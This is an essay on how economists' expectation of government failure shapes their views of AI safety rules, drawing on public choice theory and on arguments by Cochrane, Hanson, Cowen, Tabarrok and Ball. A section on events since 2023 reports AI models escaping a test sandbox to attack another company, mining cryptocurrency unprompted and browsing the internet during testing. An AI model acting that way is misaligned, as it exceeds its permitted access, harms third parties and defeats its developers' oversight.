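# How distrust of government shapes economists' views of AI safety regulation

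## What economists mean by government failure, and what AI safety rules are

Economists use the term "government failure" for a public intervention that leaves people worse off than the original problem did, or worse off than a workable alternative would have. They developed the idea from the 1950s to the 1970s in studies of subjects such as farm roads, tariffs and trucking licences, and many economists now apply it to debates about artificial intelligence. Legislators in several countries have proposed or passed laws to keep the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, from causing disasters. Many economists expect such laws to serve the companies they cover, fail to achieve their purpose, or cost more than they save. This expectation can be called the government-failure prior, because economists hold it before they read any particular bill. In statistics, a prior is a starting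 estimate that can change with evidence.

### The textbook case, and the reply to it

The usual argument for regulation starts with market failure. A factory's smoke harms people who neither own the factory nor buy from it, which economists call an externality. Because the owner does not have to pay for that harm, the factory makes more smoke than it otherwise would. Hidden information is another problem. Buyers who cannot tell a safe drug from a dangerous one will not pay extra for the safe one, so careful manufacturers lose out. A third problem is public goods, such as flood defence. The supplier cannot exclude anyone from the benefits, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay.

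All of this applies readily to AI. A developer that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the damage, knows more about the model's faults than its customers do, and earns little from safety research that rivals can read for free. The textbook remedy might be a tax or a safety standard.

In *Politics Without Romance* (2003), James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, objected to moving straight from identifying a market failure to prescribing government intervention. He recalled that Western democracies after the Second World War were allocating between a third and a half of their output through politics, while economists studied almost nothing but markets. Their theory listed how real markets fell short of an ideal. "But failure in comparison with what?" he asked. Economists were implicitly comparing markets with a government that would correct those failures perfectly.

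Public choice, the school that Buchanan helped to found, studies politics with the tools of economics. It assumes that voters, officials and lobbyists respond to their own incentives. A 2026 restatement on the economics website Econlib calls this "behavioral symmetry", meaning that economists may not assume people have nobler motives in politics than in markets.

Buchanan granted that people in political roles may act to some extent for what they believe is the general interest, and that the self-interest model predicts behavior less well in politics than in markets. But he rejected the presumption that when a market fails, a government remedy will work. This claim is modest and includes no estimate of how often or how badly officials fail.

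### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Much of the pessimism draws on Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that, contrary to a common assumption, people with a shared interest do not necessarily act on it. A farmer who would gain from a tariff gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farmers' lobby, and his dues alone are unlikely to change the outcome, so he doesn't pay. In a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson calculated that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups therefore organise, but large ones mostly do not unless they can compel their members to contribute or sell them something else. Olson cites a count of 421 American trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

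Suppose a rule earns ten firms 10 million dollars each and costs 100 million people 2 dollars each. The firms gain 100 million dollars and the public loses 200 million, so the country is 100 million dollars poorer. The rule will probably pass anyway. A single firm could pay for a 3-million-dollar lobbying campaign and still come out 7 million ahead. A citizen's afternoon is worth more than the 2 dollars at stake, so she has little reason to spend it reading about the rule, and her letter to the legislature would almost certainly change nothing. The 100 million people will not know that there was a vote. George Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that a representative who denies ten large industries their favours can expect all ten to work to elect a more obliging successor.

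The 100 million dollar loss is also an underestimate. In his 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, Gordon Tullock noted that economists deplored monopolies and tariffs, yet studies kept finding that these cost very little. The studies had left out what people spend to win such privileges. Theft only transfers a radio from one person to another, but the burglar's time and the householder's locks are a net loss to society. Anne Krueger later named the political version rent-seeking, which means spending effort to gain income through political favour instead of production. If the ten firms together spend 30 million dollars on lobbyists who could have done something useful, the country's net loss rises to 130 million.

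By the same logic, a safety rule would fail if it cost ten AI developers 10 million dollars each and spared 100 million people a harm worth 2 dollars each. The country would gain 100 million dollars, but the ten firms would lobby against the rule and hardly anyone would lobby for it. A Stanford University lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives the standard names for the two situations. A tariff for a few producers is "client politics". A rule with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits is "entrepreneurial politics", and it usually needs an enterprising person to take up the cause of the scattered beneficiaries. Safety rules appear to belong in the second category. Public choice therefore predicts too much of some kinds of safety regulation and too little of others, depending on who pays.

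Olson thought that particular industries have outsized power over questions that matter mainly to them, but that business as a whole does not, a qualification his readers often omit. Business as a whole had failed to stop either progressive taxation or social-welfare legislation. AI companies' influence over safety rules therefore depends a good deal on whether AI safety stays a technical matter between a few companies and a committee or becomes a national political dispute.

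### Why an industry might ask for rules

Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that covers them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed that some rules plainly hurt the firms they cover, but treated those as exceptions.

Stigler's reasoning begins with the power to coerce, which a government has and private parties don't. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but cash attracts new firms that take a share of it, so the industry does better to ask for control over who may enter. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers at least 5 billion dollars a year, and Stigler argued that they preferred quotas to a subsidy because they would have had to split a subsidy with every new refinery. He also cited trucking rules in Texas and Louisiana. In the early 1930s, these states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds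 of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

The evidence in Stigler's article does not fully support its thesis. When he tested his theory on the licensing of 11 occupations, more than half of the statistical coefficients were indistinguishable from zero, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses and gives its most famous sentence as the main example. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, takes a less absolute view of it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports his point that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, because an established drug company can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily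 than a small one can. If he is right, showing that a rule helps incumbents does not show that the public would be better off without it.

Economists now call this process regulatory capture, although the phrase never appears in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The term has since broadened. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, applies it only when industry influence produces an outcome against the public interest, so a bad rule that officials devised by themselves is a different kind of failure. By this definition, a company captures regulation if its lobbying makes a safety law useless, just as it does if its lobbying wins licensing rules that keep out competitors. Most of the AI policy experts in the paper's 17 interviews worried more about weak rules, or none. The sample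 was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the interviews recorded the experts' concerns rather than how often each outcome occurs.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offers an explanation of how a rule can still pass when its beneficiaries are scattered. He developed it after reviewing federal regulations and finding, to his surprise, that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing the rules. In his example, Baptists support laws that close bars on Sunday because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support the same laws because the closures send them customers. The Baptists supply the moral case, and the bootleggers supply money and political influence.

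Bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that they want a ban on Sunday sales but would never back a ban on Sunday drinking. His favourite case was the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the requirement.

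The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI. It casts safety advocates, many of them sincere, as the Baptists, and the large developers as the bootleggers, who can bear compliance costs that would bankrupt a smaller rival. The story is plausible, but the same pattern turns up behind nearly every rule. Yandle half admits this when he remarks that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". Finding the pattern therefore doesn't show whether a rule is good or bad, since the Baptists are sometimes right.

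Rules can also go wrong without anybody profiting. Yandle gave the example of catalytic converters, which were fitted to American cars to cut emissions. They work only with unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded. To save money, some drivers used leaded petrol, which ruined the converters, and their cars then polluted more than they would have with slightly modified engines. Yandle partly blamed the incentives of regulators, who save themselves trouble by choosing uniform rules that are easy to enforce and hard to get wrong.

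Economists use the term "government failure" both for a safety rule that backfires, raising the risk it was supposed to lower, and for the much milder case of a rule that works but costs too much. Brookings' *Government Failure vs. Market Failure* has a category for "expensive" successes, policies whose benefits exceed their costs although the costs are higher than necessary. Calling a rule a government failure in that sense is an argument for a better rule rather than for no rule.

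### The nirvana objection

Harold Demsetz (1969) stated the public choice complaint sharply in *Information and Efficiency*, a critique of Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had shown ways in which a free market might produce too little innovation and had then, according to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, simply assumed that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the best outcome. Demsetz conceded that ideal intervention might help but objected that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

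Demsetz called the mistake the nirvana approach. In a passage quoted in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021), he describes an analyst who compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap, and declares the existing arrangement inefficient. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare real institutions instead, using the ideal only as a measuring stick and choosing whichever available arrangement comes closest to it. He named three fallacies that he thought the nirvana approach invited. "The grass is greener" amounts to assuming that the alternative must be better because the present is bad, "the free lunch" that it costs nothing, and "the people could be different" that it will have better people to run it.

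Economists mostly raise this objection against people who want more regulation, but it applies equally to comparing a real regulator, with its delays and lobbyists, to an ideal market in which every developer takes full account of the damage it might do. Econlib's *The Other Kind of Romance in Politics* describes the corresponding temptation among admirers of public choice, who dream of doing away with politics altogether.

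The R Street Institute comes close to making the reverse of the error Demsetz described, because it compares legislatures as they are with a market as it might become. In place of safety legislation it recommends "private ordering", meaning insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing private rule-makers, and it expects competition among them to tend towards the optimum quantity of rules. The institute itself says that private governance of AI has not yet reached full scale. One of its models is the credit-rating agency, but rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and the banks that issued those securities paid for the grades.

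### The rules in dispute

In *The theory of government failure*, Julian Le Grand (1991) concluded that the form and size of government failure depend on whether the government provides, subsidises or regulates a service. Kinds of regulation also need to be distinguished from one another. "AI safety rules" is a loose name for several quite different instruments, which differ most in how much they leave to an official's judgment.

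Disclosure rules leave officials the least discretion. A developer must publish or report its safety plans, test results or accidents, but does not need permission to release a model. An official checks whether the report arrived and perhaps whether it is honest. That leaves little for an industry to capture, though the fixed cost of paperwork is a greater burden on small firms.

Under liability law, people harmed by an AI model can sue its developer, and a court decides what the developer owes. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand. Yandle favored this kind of law for pollution, arguing that judges are somewhat unpredictable and that an industry with a national market cannot build a cartel around their rulings. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets and the very worst disasters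 may leave nobody to sue.

In an outside audit, a third party checks whether the developer does what it says, or whether the model meets some standard. Much of the discretion then passes to whoever writes the standard and accredits the auditors. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do when bond issuers pay for their own ratings.

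Under prior approval, also called licensing, a developer may not release a model until an official body allows it. Public choice economists fear this instrument most, and with reason, because it controls entry to the market, and Stigler thought every politically powerful industry would seek such control. It is also the only one of the four instruments so far that can stop a dangerous model before release even when its developer is determined to go ahead.

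A pause stops all AI developers from doing certain work for a time, such as training models above a certain size. Officials have little discretion if the pause has a fixed end date, but almost total discretion if it lasts until they are satisfied that the work can resume. Some proposals would pause development indirectly by halting the construction of data centres.

These rules target catastrophic harms, on the scale of mass deaths, rather than lost jobs or biased decisions. The most extreme harms, human extinction or permanent collapse, are called existential. The usual fears are that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon or attack vital infrastructure, or that a very capable system will act against the people meant to control it.

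Critics do not always distinguish between the risks that AI safety rules address. The R Street Institute includes everything from unemployment to extinction in AI safety. It devotes several paragraphs to evidence that the fear of unemployment may be exaggerated, but gives no estimate of the risk of extinction. It concludes that legislation creates openings for regulatory capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks".

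AI safety rules do create openings for capture, but choosing between a rule and no rule also requires considering the harm the rule might prevent. Waste and favouritism that would be reason enough to reject a licensing scheme for hairdressers might be acceptable in a scheme that lowers the chance of mass deaths, though not necessarily in one that does nothing about the danger or makes it worse. The main question is whether economists who distrust AI safety rules have weighed the regulator's likely failures against the size of the risk, or have rejected the rules from a general expectation of government failure without considering the risk.

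## The argument that regulators know too little to act in advance

Public choice economists distrust the incentives of officials. A separate objection to AI safety rules is that nobody yet knows what AI will do, so nobody can write good rules for it in advance. This objection would hold even if every official were honest and hard-working. Three American economists have made it in well-known essays: John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University. They give similar advice for different reasons, so evidence that should persuade one of them need not persuade the others.

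### Cochrane's burden of proof

In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, written for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's collection *The Digitalist Papers* (September 2024), Cochrane argues that commentators have never correctly foreseen how a new technology, from movable type to Twitter, would affect politics and society. Looms, cars and aeroplanes all had dangerous side effects, he says, and people dealt with them as they appeared. "There has always been time to learn," he writes, and to regulate where necessary once people understood the problems.

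His main example is aviation. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. In a July 2026 interview on the Cato Institute's podcast, he said more bluntly that nobody needed a regulator to tell Orville Wright which way to put the flaps. Alfred Kahn, the economist who removed price controls from American airlines in the 1970s, gave a similar answer when asked how the industry would evolve. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin*, he said that if he knew the best arrangement he "could just order it". But Kahn was deregulating fares, and the government continued to regulate aircraft safety.

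Cochrane also thinks people overlook the harm early rules do. He cites the Chinese emperors who banned ocean voyages around 1430, when their ships were far larger than any in Europe, and Europe's near-ban on genetically modified crops. He exaggerates when he says one such crop, rice with added vitamin A, has saved the eyesight of millions, since farmers have hardly grown it. But he is right that the benefits of a blocked technology are easy to ignore because nobody sees them.

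The blogger chandsooran, in *Cochrane’s Law*, reduces the essay to the rule that governments should not regulate a new technology until they have enough experience to understand its full impact. Cochrane himself asks for less, a concrete understanding of the problems, which can come long before anyone understands the full impact.

In the Cato interview, Cochrane described how economists are supposed to justify a regulation. They start by presuming that markets work. Anyone who wants to regulate must first document a market failure, then show how the regulation could fix it, and then consider how regulation tends to fail and how to avoid repeating those failures. Cochrane said supporters of AI rules had not managed the first step and had offered only that AI "could do something".

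He was attacking a statement by more than 200 economists that emphasized jobs most, and his complaint is fair as far as jobs go. A worker whose employer no longer needs her has suffered a loss, but economists do not count that in itself as a market failure. But catastrophic risk is as plain an externality as factory smoke, and the second and third steps are the difficult ones for that risk.

Cochrane's presumption against regulation probably matters more than his steps, because the side that carries the burden of proof loses when evidence is thin. An economist who demands proof that a rule will work can block nearly every rule, just as an official who demanded proof that a model was safe would block nearly every model. Demsetz, who wanted analysts to compare real institutions with each other, put the burden of proof on neither side.

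Existing law would still apply to AI while regulators waited. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, calls itself a "defense of doing less" and argues that the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case, can already deal with new technologies. Judges rule on particular harms that have usually already happened, so they need to predict less than a legislature does, but their rulings come too late to prevent those harms.

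Cochrane objects most sharply to prior approval. He regards a chatbot as a means of communication because it passes knowledge from some people to others, and he says that governments asked to vet a means of communication in advance will censor it. He predicts that an official with power over a model's release would start by asking it who won the 2020 American election, or about Tiananmen Square. In a passage of his essay that Managerial Econ (2024) reprints, he recalls that the Catholic Church responded to the printing press with widespread censorship. He also cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over American officials pressuring social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful.

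The danger is serious if the law lets officials reject any model they consider unsafe. It is smaller if the law only lets them test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, because those tests do not require reviewing what the model says about an election. Officials might still stretch their powers. The comparison with printing has also weakened as developers have turned models into agents, which not only answer questions but also carry out tasks on computers and could break into a company's servers.

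### Hanson's case for learning later

In "AI risk, again", a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson addresses the fear that people will lose control of AI. He accepts that AI will have enormous effects. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Some time in the next few centuries, he expects it to go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster, most likely because of AI.

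Hanson begins with a control problem that people already have. Managers, politicians and generals divert to themselves some of the value of the organisations they run. He calls this income rents, and treats its size as a rough measure of how poorly people control large organisations. He says these organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with any individual. Competition between organisations keeps the rents tolerable.

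Humans who own ventures run by AI would be slower and less competent than their managers, so the rents those managers extract might double or quadruple. Hanson thinks people could live with that. If managers now divert 5 per cent of a company's value, and AI managers diverted 20 per cent of a company ten times as large, the owners' share would still be worth more than eight times what it was before. An AI would occasionally seize a venture outright, but Hanson thinks humanity as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world.

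Hanson argues that owners should still try to control their ventures, but that such efforts work best when people can study actual systems in use. Someone in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the weapons and organisations of the 20th century. He concludes that people should mostly save their resources for later, or spend them on controlling existing organisations better.

The people Hanson is answering instead imagine that one small venture stumbles on an extremely powerful innovation, and its system suddenly grows more powerful than the rest of the world put together, an event known in these debates as "foom". For this to happen, Hanson says, the venture must keep the innovation from its rivals, and the system must coordinate its own enormous operations and have plans and goals of its own. Those goals must also conflict badly with its owners' goals, even though the system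 passed their tests. He accepts that this is logically possible but considers it far from anything in past experience. He thinks ordinary testing will have plenty of time to catch the problem if the transition takes a decade.

Hanson's reassurance depends on failures staying separate. If thousands of companies run the same few models, a fault in one model affects all of its customers at once, and competition between those companies gives less protection. Rents are also a poor measure of disasters, because they mostly reflect what people lose through organisations they own or deal with. They would largely leave out the deaths of strangers in an epidemic whose pathogen was designed with the help of a company's model. Such an epidemic could also happen without foom, the very rapid self-improvement of a single AI system.

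### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In an essay also from March 2023, Cowen (2023) makes the most sweeping claim of the three, that AI is a transformational technology and will end a long period in which most Americans experienced no radical technological change. He compares it to the printing press, whose effects nobody foresaw at the start. By his account, these included the scientific revolution but also the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press.

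He therefore declines to debate human extinction on the pessimists' terms. The right response, he says, is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also suspects that long discussion distorts people's judgment by making them gloomier. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story of destruction is easy to tell, while nobody can describe in detail how a good future would work.

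Cowen's second claim is that people face upheaval whether or not they develop AI, so they may as well get the benefits. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replies that the old stability is ending anyway, with American dominance also under strain. He sees no prospect of an international agreement and would not want to wait for a Chinese version of the technology. "We should take the plunge," he writes, though he supports research on making AI do what people intend and has funded some of it.

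The chance of disaster may be substantial even if every individual scenario is unlikely. If there were a hundred separate routes to catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and only one could happen, the total chance would be 10 per cent. Cowen's agnosticism gives no reason to think the number of routes is small. His argument against standing still applies mainly to a pause, since a developer can go ahead while reporting accidents and admitting auditors.

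The three economists have different kinds of ignorance in mind. Cowen appeals to his "inner Hayekian", after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Cowen extends this to the future as a whole, which he thinks argument cannot make predictable. Hanson thinks the ignorance is temporary. Regulators will learn more as the systems appear, so waiting has value, as it does for an investor who delays building a factory until she knows how well the product sells. Cochrane uses ignorance to decide who bears the burden of proof. A documented market failure with a workable remedy ought to satisfy him, and concrete control problems in real systems ought to persuade Hanson. Even a carefully argued forecast of catastrophe would probably not persuade Cowen.

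### Mistakes that people can survive and see

Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* cites a 2022 industry estimate that a person could fly every day for 25,214 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. But about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, according to Vivaero's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* (2025).

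But those deaths were spread over many accidents, the worst of which killed 583 people at Tenerife in 1977. Everyone knew about that accident, investigators could examine the wreckage, and airlines could change their procedures before the next flight. An AI accident that killed millions of people would be a terrible way to learn, and human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Under the 737's rule book, a regulator must also certify a new design before it carries passengers. Cochrane's comparison is therefore an argument about when to introduce prior approval, and it leaves open whether AI is still at the stage aircraft had reached in 1910.

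Cochrane supplies a counterexample to his own rule. He writes that the world has almost certainly just had its first pandemic from a human-engineered virus, and that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was what needed regulating. If he is right, the regulation was needed before the accident, and waiting for experience led to millions of deaths. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, which is a different problem for learning by trial and error, because years later scientists cannot agree on what the error was or whether anyone made one.

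The value of waiting depends on how likely a warning is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a type of AI will cause a disaster costing 1,000 billion dollars, and a rule costing 10 billion would prevent it. A government could adopt the rule now or only if a warning comes. If a real danger would give a timely warning nine times in ten, waiting has an expected cost of about 5.5 billion dollars, less than the cost of the rule, so the government should wait. If the warning would come only seven times in ten, the expected cost rises to about 15 billion, and it should adopt the rule now. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the rule works, which Cochrane would not accept, and that the government responds to the warning in time.

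Ignorance is also a reason to doubt that going without rules is safe. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that "unknown unknowns" were a bigger danger than cyberattacks, yet his essay, as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, ends with "Relax. It's going to be great." That is a forecast, as is Cowen's view that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Anton Korinek, an organiser of the economists' statement, told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog", and offered this as a reason to act. Ignorance is a reason to proceed cautiously, but giving control to regulators doesn't help if they also know too little. It supports rules that produce information and that governments can easily reverse much more than it supports detailed technical standards.

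In a reply to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader agreed that governments would regulate AI badly but drew a more drastic conclusion. He preferred an international pause because it demands less technical competence from governments. A pause is simpler to write than a safety standard, but officials would still have to detect violations and decide when it was safe to resume, and deciding when to resume requires the knowledge they lack.

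### Making companies reveal what they know

Hayek argued that central planners lack the knowledge they need because it is scattered among many people. But the company that built a frontier model holds much of what anyone knows about that model's faults. Economists call this asymmetric information, and it is an easier problem to solve than if nobody had the knowledge.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer harshly criticises existing laws. He says he works with companies that have dropped hiring algorithms which chose more on merit than human judgment alone did, because the legal risk was not worth taking. But he thinks there is a better way to regulate. In his view, the difficulty is that regulators cannot observe a company's true costs, motives and daily behaviour, and the company can exploit this.

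A regulator can sort models without knowing anything about how they work by using the standard technique in economics, which is to offer companies a choice that reveals what they believe. For example, a developer might have to either submit a model to outside testing, at a cost of 50 million dollars in fees and delay, or skip the tests and promise to pay 1 billion dollars if the model causes a serious accident. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 1 per cent expects to lose 10 million dollars by skipping the tests, so it skips them. One that puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose 200 million, so it chooses the tests.

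This fails if the developer could not pay the billion dollars or is overconfident. It also assumes that the developer has some idea of the risk. If the developer knows as little as the regulator, it has nothing to reveal, and Cowen's objection applies again.

Hadfield and Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments set the goals and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would compete to find good methods. Officials would then need less technical knowledge, but they would still have to judge whether a private regulator had met the goals.

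Reporting rules are a simpler remedy. Fryer lists New York's requirement that frontier developers report safety incidents within 72 hours as part of a regulatory structure he calls "largely incoherent". Yet such a rule gives the regulator some of the information he complains it lacks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says one purpose of the European Union's version is to reduce this information asymmetry, although the guidance on what companies must report is not binding.

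### What has happened since 2023

Hanson wrote in 2023 that he would rather work harder on controls "when we better see concrete serious control problems to manage". He added that the chatbots of the time were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves, act as full agents across a very broad range of tasks and hide their intentions.

Concrete problems have since appeared. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had asked the models to find software vulnerabilities and had removed the usual guardrails. According to Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation, Palisade Research, evaluates AI models, the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out and did so anyway. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026),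 which quotes him, also describes a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that tried to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative, and an Anthropic model that emailed the company's head of model safety during testing to say it was surfing the internet.

This partly supports Hanson's view. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, no system suddenly became far more powerful, and developers learned about the problem from real models, as he said they would. But the condition he set for working harder on controls has been met. Similar trouble at three competing developers also suggests a fault common to current methods, which is a problem for an argument that relies on failures staying small and separate.

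The incident also passes the first step of Cochrane's test, because another company's experiment harmed Hugging Face. The second step remains hard. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) points out that biologists who work with dangerous viruses must follow strict containment rules, while AI developers need not. But OpenAI already wanted to contain its models and failed, and it is not obvious that an official would have known better how to do it.

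The case for making developers report such failures is stronger. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and quotes an Axios report that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". That total probably includes many trivial episodes, but outsiders cannot tell how many. Regulators and rival developers can learn little from these episodes if the companies do not disclose them.

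California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has acted much as Cochrane says governments do, by regulating after the problems appeared. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face about two months earlier.

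## The argument that political incentives will bend safety rules to other ends

Officials who understood AI perfectly might still write bad rules if they had something else to gain. Critics have described four ways this could happen. Most are bloggers and think-tank writers rather than academic economists, but they reason much as public choice economists do. Some of their arguments predict that safety rules will be costly. Others predict that the rules will backfire, in which case the case against them is stronger the more dangerous AI is.

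### Short horizons and military rivalry

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, makes the broadest version of this argument. He expects governments to ignore the harm from a global catastrophe because most of it would fall outside any one country's borders and after its next election. He says they already pass huge debts on to future taxpayers, and spend billions subsidising fossil fuels while neglecting a carbon tax. But he thinks they do have strong reasons to compete with other governments and to hand out favours to small, well-organised groups. At a 2023 congressional hearing on AI, for example, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

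Favours like these make regulation costly. Tabarrok goes further and argues that rules for private developers will not stop governments from racing to put AI into weapons, policing and propaganda, or from training larger models of their own, perhaps with less skill at safety than companies have. He thinks government control would slow AI as a whole but speed up the most dystopian uses relative to the rest. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments built nuclear weapons but held back nuclear power.

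This argument claims that regulation would backfire, but it doesn't explain how regulation would increase the danger. If armies will race whatever happens, a rule for private companies leaves the military danger unchanged. David Mathers, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that regulation and military spending are separate choices. A government can leave companies alone and spend heavily on military AI, or do the reverse. He added that armies borrow from commercial research, so a rule that slows companies slows armies too.

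In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that campaigners who convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future will get a military research programme instead of a halt. He may be right, but this is an objection to a way of campaigning, and governments hardly need campaigners any more to tell them that AI matters.

Rivalry can also lead governments to regulate too little. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says many policymakers since 2022 have embraced the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. That is a government failure in public choice terms, but fewer safety rules would not fix it.

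Tabarrok also overstates how much of a catastrophe a selfish government could ignore. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a US government that cared only about them would overlook 96 per cent of the deaths in a global disaster. But it would still have more than 300 million people to protect, which is good reason to spend something on prevention, though it would spend too little. Elections also give politicians less reason to neglect a danger as it gets closer, because the disaster may happen during their own term.

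On the online forum LessWrong, a reader called cousin_it asked why anyone would trust firms instead of governments to handle AI risk, since firms care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at taking the future into account, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire has a reason not to exhaust his soil, because the farm would then sell for less, but a politician about to leave office lacks that incentive because he can't sell his position.

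This answer works well for soil, which belongs to the farmer, but poorly for harm to strangers. Suppose an AI company is worth 500 billion dollars and a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 20 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 200 billion dollars. The shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most 5 billion, and they gain from releasing the model if it adds 10 billion to profits. The share price reflects the distant future, but only the owners' gains and losses in it. Tabarrok himself calls firms' incentives "very misaligned in important ways", and says the question is whether governments can be relied on to improve them.

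His essay gives good reason to expect governments to exempt their own armies from safety rules and to undervalue harm abroad. It is a much better argument against governments taking over AI development than against rules for private developers.

### An agency with too little to do

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worries less about safety rules than about the people hired to enforce them. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagined what would become of an agency that California was then considering. Early versions of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have created the agency, called the Frontier Model Division. The bill would also have made developers write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists reviewing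 developers' annual certification reports first among the division's duties.

Ball assumes that over the next 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the livelihoods of groups with political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. Ball also assumes that regulators respond to pressure from these groups, or from politicians who respond to them.

He then asks the reader to imagine working at the division. The FBI will take over the case if someone uses a model to knock out a water treatment plant, and otherwise there is little to do except file the companies' paperwork. The staff of a new agency want to prove their worth, so they look for dangers to police.

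Meanwhile, parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, or send them to private schools that use it to keep fees down. Public schools lose pupils and then lay off staff. The teachers' unions, among the most powerful forces in Californian politics, treat this as an emergency. Legislators start asking whether AI tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens when a child asks one how to make a bomb. The division has no authority over schools, but it oversees the frontier models the tutors run on, it has the experts, and the legislators control its budget.

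So an official rereads a safety certificate that a developer has filed. Experts disagree about what good safety practice is, and the bill requires only "reasonable" assurance, so he can easily find something to doubt. He writes a stern letter, then demands the company's internal records, and perhaps there is a lawsuit. At the next session, grateful legislators give the division more staff and more powers. Under the draft Ball was reading, the division could already decide how much computing power someone had to spend on adapting a frontier model before the adapted version came under its control.

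The harm Ball predicts is that children will go without good tutors, and that patients and legal clients will miss out in the same way. Nothing in his story makes a catastrophe more likely, although officials who are busy with schools presumably have less time to deal with weapons. When readers pressed him in the comments on Hyperdimensional, he said that if the dangers never appeared, California would have two dozen "LLM police" and would at least have wasted their salaries.

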